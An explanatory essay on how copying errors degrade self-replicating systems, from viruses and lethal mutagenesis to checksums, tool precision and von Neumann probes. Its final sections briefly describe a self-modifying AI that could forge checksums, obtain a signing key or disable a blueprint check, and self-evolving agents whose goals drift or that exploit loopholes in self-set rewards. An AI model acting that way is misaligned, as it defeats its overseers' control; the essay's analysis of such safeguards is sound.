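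The ratchet turns faster in small populations because selection is weaker relative to chance. Wylie and Shakhnovich (2012), in *Mutation Induced Extinction in Finite Populations*, treat extinction as a joint effect of population size and mutation rate. Harmful mutations can shrink a population, which then accumulates them faster. ASU News' *Mutational meltdown* (2020) credits the biologist Michael Lynch with first describing this feedback, in work on endangered species.

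### The error threshold

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen examined how much information selection can preserve when copying is imperfect. Take a sequence of L bases, the chemical letters of DNA or RNA, and let u be the chance of miscopying each one. A whole copy is correct with probability (1 − u)ᴸ, or about e⁻ᵘᴸ. Suppose the correct sequence leaves σ times as many offspring as its mutants do. It can hold its own against them only if σe⁻ᵘᴸ is greater than 1, which means

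L < ln(σ)/u.

With an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and a tenfold advantage, the limit is 2.3 × 10,000, or about 23,000 bases. Raising the advantage to a thousandfold would only triple the limit, whereas cutting the error rate to a tenth would raise it tenfold. Coronaviruses, whose genomes have about 30,000 bases, are among the few RNA viruses with an enzyme that corrects copying errors.

Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005) explain in *Quasispecies Made Simple* that a population that crosses the error threshold loses its fittest type to a less fit one that tolerates errors better, but does not necessarily die out. Suppose the fittest type leaves three offspring and a more tolerant type leaves two. If errors ruin half of the first type's offspring and a quarter of the second's, each leaves 1.5 good copies. With slightly more errors, the more tolerant type takes over, although the population still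 grows by almost half every generation. The population goes extinct only if even the best-replicating type leaves less than one good copy of itself.

### Driving a virus towards extinction

Doctors might be able to use this second threshold against viruses by giving patients a drug that makes the virus miscopy itself. Virologists call the method *lethal mutagenesis*.

Researchers used the drug ribavirin to test the effect of extra mutations on poliovirus. The virus builds ribavirin into its RNA, where it can pair with either of two bases, so the next copy often gets the wrong one. Without the drug, new genomes had an average of two mutations among their 7,441 bases after several rounds of copying. A high dose raised the average to 15, and ribavirin cut the production of infectious virus by more than 99%. If each mutation had a one-in-three chance of disabling the virus, the 13 extra mutations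 alone would reduce infectious virus by about 99%. Ribavirin also interferes with an enzyme that helps cells make the components of RNA, so mutations may not explain the whole effect.

*Does Mutational Robustness Inhibit Extinction by Lethal Mutagenesis in Viral Populations?* lists eight viruses, including HIV and hepatitis C, whose populations have been severely reduced or driven extinct by mutagenic drugs. *West Nile virus unmasked*, a recent review, describes two newer drugs as promising against West Nile virus, but one of them, molnupiravir, has not yet been tested against it.

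The mutation rate needed to drive a virus extinct depends partly on how fast the virus can multiply. When lethal mutations cause most of the loss in fitness, *Lethal mutagenesis and evolutionary epidemiology* finds that this critical rate is the virus's maximum growth rate divided by the share of mutations that are lethal. Halving the maximum growth rate by other means, such as a second drug, would therefore halve the mutation rate needed.

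### Why errors rarely limit ordinary species

Ellery and Eiben (2019), in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, put the error rate in copying human DNA at about one per 100 million bases. With six billion bases, a child would have around 60 new mutations. If two of these were harmful, average fitness would be e⁻², or 14% of the maximum. Taken literally, this means each couple would need the capacity to raise about 15 children to keep the population steady, but human populations have grown with far fewer.

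One explanation is that the load of real people is measured against an imaginary person who has no harmful mutations. Much of the disadvantage may also appear only when individuals compete. An oak with slightly weak roots may lose its place to a neighbour with better ones, but oaks still fill the forest if every oak has a similar flaw.

Most species also produce many more offspring than can survive. An oak drops thousands of acorns, and only one has to survive to replace it. If mutations kill 63% of the seedlings, the others get more light and a larger share of them survive. Crowding would have killed most of the lost seedlings anyway, so the mutation load has little effect on the final number of trees.

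### Copying a digital blueprint

A machine can check its instructions much more thoroughly than a cell can. The enzyme that copies a cell's DNA can proofread by backing up, cutting out a mismatched base and trying again. But Wylie and Shakhnovich point out that viruses and bacteria keep no master copy of their genome, so an error that escapes repair is passed on to every later copy.

Suppose the blueprint and software for a self-replicating factory take up a trillion bits, or 125 gigabytes. According to Ellery and Eiben, space systems routinely achieve an error rate of one bit in a billion, which would leave about 1,000 wrong bits in each copy. By Eigen's formula, if correct copies had a tenfold advantage, selection could preserve only 2.3 billion bits at that error rate, so selection alone could not protect the blueprint.

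The factory can instead divide the blueprint into a million blocks and store a *checksum* with each one, a 64-bit number calculated from the block's contents. The new factory recalculates every checksum and copies again the roughly 1,000 blocks that don't match. About one of those fails again, and a third attempt almost certainly corrects it. A faulty block passes only if its checksum matches by chance, which happens about once in 18 billion billion times. With 1,000 faulty blocks per copy, an error would go undetected about once in 18 million billion copies, or 180,000 copies for every star in the Galaxy.

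Checksums can fail if the parent's blueprint has already decayed and the parent calculates new checksums from the damaged version. The offspring's blueprint would then pass the check despite containing the parent's errors. An industry on Earth could avoid this by keeping master copies in several places and comparing every factory's blueprint with them. The thousandth generation would be checked against the same original as the first, so errors could not accumulate over generations as they do in Muller's ratchet.

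A von Neumann probe has to carry the master copy of its blueprint with it. It could store three copies and set each bit to the value that at least two of them share. Suppose the blueprint is a trillion bits long and radiation flips one bit in a million in each copy every century. If the probe compares and repairs the copies once a century, about three bits will have flipped in two of the copies, and the probe will keep the wrong value for those bits. If it repairs them every year, it can expect only about 0.03 wrong bits a century. Ellery and Eiben suggest five copies and several layers of error-correcting code. As layers are added, the error rate falls exponentially, while memory use rises only in proportion to the number of layers.

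A microscopic replicator would have less room for such checks and would make far more copies. A gram of Freitas's smallest replicators, with 70 million atoms each, would contain about 700 trillion machines. Even one uncorrected error per trillion copies would produce about 700 faulty machines. Freitas and Merkle describe a design that keeps the instructions outside the replicators and broadcasts them, so the machines store no instructions that could mutate.

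### Tools that lose their precision

A self-replicating machine can pass on a fault that is not in its blueprint. Freitas and Merkle report the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix's example of a badly built robot arm that makes other arms with the same fault. They also quote the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who likens such faults to disorders caused by prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold.

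Whether these faults accumulate depends on how much of its error a tool passes on to the next. Suppose each new tool inherits a fraction a of its parent's error and adds a new error of one micrometre. The table starts with a tool that has no error.

| Fraction of error inherited (a) | Error after 10 generations | Error after 50 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 micrometre | 1 micrometre |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
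| 1 | 10 | 50 |
| 1.1 | 16 | 1,164 |

If a is below 1, the error settles at 1/(1 − a) micrometres. Otherwise it keeps growing until the tools no longer work. Biologists found the same two outcomes when they modelled ribosomes, which might pass on their inaccuracy to the new ribosomes they help make. Living cells are normally accurate enough for the error to settle.

A factory can bring *a* close to zero by measuring its products against a standard that its parent did not make. Atoms of a given kind emit light of the same wavelength near any star, so a laser can provide a standard of length. Machinists can also make flat surfaces without a flat original, by grinding three plates against one another in turn. Methods like these have let people use crude machine tools to build more precise ones. They also show when a worn tool needs replacing.

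The factory must also build the measuring instruments, which adds to the parts it needs for closure. It needs a separate test for every property that matters, including the purity of its silicon and the hardness of its steel. A fault that no test detects can still pass to the next generation.

### Kowald's imperfect probes

Kowald (2016) argues in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* that probe builders would never devote enough resources to precision to prevent this decline. He is concerned with physical errors in cutting, welding and assembly, which could ruin a line of probes without changing its software.

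In Kowald's illustration, each generation performs 5% worse than the one before, and replication stops after 45 generations, when performance falls to 10% of the original. If stars are five light years apart, the probes can get no further than 225 light years from home. Their spread also slows along the way, because worse machinery takes longer to build a copy. They cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years but need another 114,000 years for the next 100.

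Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe that copied itself indefinitely, but argues that they would not want to. He assumes first that builders live a few thousand years at most, so they care more about early results than about what probes find 40,000 years later. He also assumes that their resources are limited, so they save time and equipment wherever they can. Because quality checks take both, the fastest probe to build is one whose descendants eventually fail.

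The argument depends heavily on how much precision slows copying, which Kowald doesn't estimate. In his illustration, the first copy takes 500 years to build and each trip takes another 500. If preventing all deterioration made every copy take 10% longer, the precise probes would be ahead by the time they reached the fifth star, after about 5,300 years. If it added only 1%, they would be ahead by the second star, well within the lifespans Kowald allows. Even if it doubled the building time, they would be ahead by the time they had travelled 110 light years.

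Selection could also preserve some lines of probes. In Kowald's model all probes deteriorate equally, but real copies would vary. If each undamaged probe built four copies and 30% of them were undamaged, it would leave 1.2 undamaged successors on average, so an undamaged line could continue while the others failed.

Ellery replies to Kowald that error-correcting codes and limits on the number of generations would prevent errors from accumulating, and that measurement and calibration would keep manufacturing accurate. Kowald's main concern is errors outside the software, which calibration addresses but the codes don't. A single civilisation that valued precision would also undermine his explanation for why no probes are visible.

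### Counting generations

Designers may want a line of machines to stop copying itself after a set number of generations. Human cells grown in a laboratory divide about 50 times and then stop, partly because the protective ends of their chromosomes, called *telomeres*, get shorter at each division. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) proposes a similar counter for machines on the Moon. Each machine would have a row of blank memory cells and would physically remove one before each round of copying. Its offspring would inherit the shortened row, and copying would stop when no cells were left.

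If every machine builds two others in each round and keeps working, the population triples each time, reaching 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, after thirteen rounds. Each machine needs a second counter to stop it after two offspring. If that counter fails, the machine can multiply without limit, much as a cancer cell does. If one copy in a million had this fault, a population of 1.6 million would probably include at least one. As a backup, Ellery suggests storing a computer virus in each machine that disables its neural networks if it begins a third copy. Building only one offspring per round would avoid the need for the second counter, but reaching a similar population would take 20 or 21 rounds.

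The counter is better suited to the Moon than to the Galaxy. Ellery calculates that 24 rounds would produce 424 billion probes, enough to explore the Galaxy, though his formula gives 282 billion. But 24 trips of ten light years would reach only 240 light years from home. Crossing the Galaxy in such trips would take 10,000 rounds, and a counter set that high would not usefully limit the number of probes.

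On the Moon, designers could also leave closure incomplete. Ellery and Eiben's machines need sodium and chlorine from Earth, and metals such as tungsten and nickel from a central mine. Cutting off either supply would stop replication, even in a machine whose counter had failed.

### Exact copies cannot adapt

The checks that stop copying errors from degrading a replicator also stop it from evolving. Freitas and Merkle list three conditions for evolution by natural selection: replicators multiply, offspring resemble their parents, and the resemblance is imperfect. Exact copies don't meet the third condition. If the environment changes, a bacterial population may already include a few mutants that can cope, but identical machines may all fail.

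Freitas and Merkle think safety is worth this drawback, and they want a machine not to replicate if its checksum is wrong. Engineered machines may also be naturally bad at evolving, because a random change to a precise design usually breaks it. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) tested randomly generated self-copying programs in Avida, a simulated world much like Tierra. Ellery and Eiben cite it as evidence that a replicator need not be able to evolve. In the extreme case, every possible mutation stops the replicator from copying itself.

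An industry directed by AI would not need random mutations to adapt. Engineers or AI systems could find the cause of a problem, test a new design and send it to every factory. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares how fast such redesign and natural selection work. In its model, every individual chooses one of two actions, and only those that choose the right one for that generation reproduce. If the first action is right in 80% of generations, a population grows fastest in the long run when 80% of its members choose it. A population that splits evenly would typically be about a seventh as large after ten generations.

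Natural selection can correct an even split only by spreading lines that already behave better, which is slow if those lines start out rare. Individuals that learn and pass on what they learn can improve faster. When learning is effective enough, agents improve fastest by creating several variants of themselves, testing them and keeping the best.

But the tests have to measure the right thing. Lo and Zhao show that if an agent's evaluator wrongly treats an even split as ideal, testing more variants only brings the agent to the wrong answer sooner. Its scores improve while its real losses continue. Selection may eventually correct the mistake, but it favours whatever multiplies fastest, which may not be what the machines' owners want.

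### Machines that rewrite themselves

Self-modification could bring back the inherited variation that exact copying removes. Lo and Zhao describe the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system in which AI agents change their own code, test the results and keep successful changes for later generations. AIDE², a research agent from 2026, also repeatedly rewrites itself. These systems copy only software, but a factory that copied its controlling AI would copy any changes the AI had made to itself.

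A checksum detects accidental changes, but it would not stop an AI that rewrote its instructions on purpose, because the AI could calculate a new checksum to match. Designers could instead make each factory reject any blueprint without a digital signature from whoever keeps the master copy. That would work only while the AI could not obtain the signing key or disable the check. Ellery and Eiben would go further and freeze the machines' neural networks so that the machines cannot learn after construction. They doubt that anyone can fully control learning or evolution, and warn that partial control creates an illusion of safety.

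Goals could change along with abilities. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) warns that as an agent evolves, its goals may drift from what people intended, and that it may exploit loopholes in rewards it defines for itself. This resembles the loss of precision in tools, because an AI that judges its successor by its own standards can pass on its errors along with new ones. Independent tests, which Lo and Zhao recommend, would provide an outside standard, but nobody has one for goals that is as dependable as the wavelength of light is for length.

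Natural selection among machines would probably be too slow to matter while an industry on Earth was growing rapidly. Suppose one machine in a million neglects its assigned work and so multiplies 10% faster than the rest. If the others double every year, its descendants would need about 200 years to equal them in number, but a solar-powered industry would run out of land after about eight doublings, or eight years. Selection could continue after that as machines wore out and others replaced them. A deliberate change could spread much faster, because an AI that controlled updates could alter every machine at once.

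Probes would have much more time to evolve, because they would go through thousands of generations while crossing the Galaxy. They would also be too far apart for anyone to compare them regularly with a master copy. If they could redesign themselves, those that spent less time studying each star and more time building copies would reach new stars first. After enough generations, most of the probes at the front might barely study the stars they reach.
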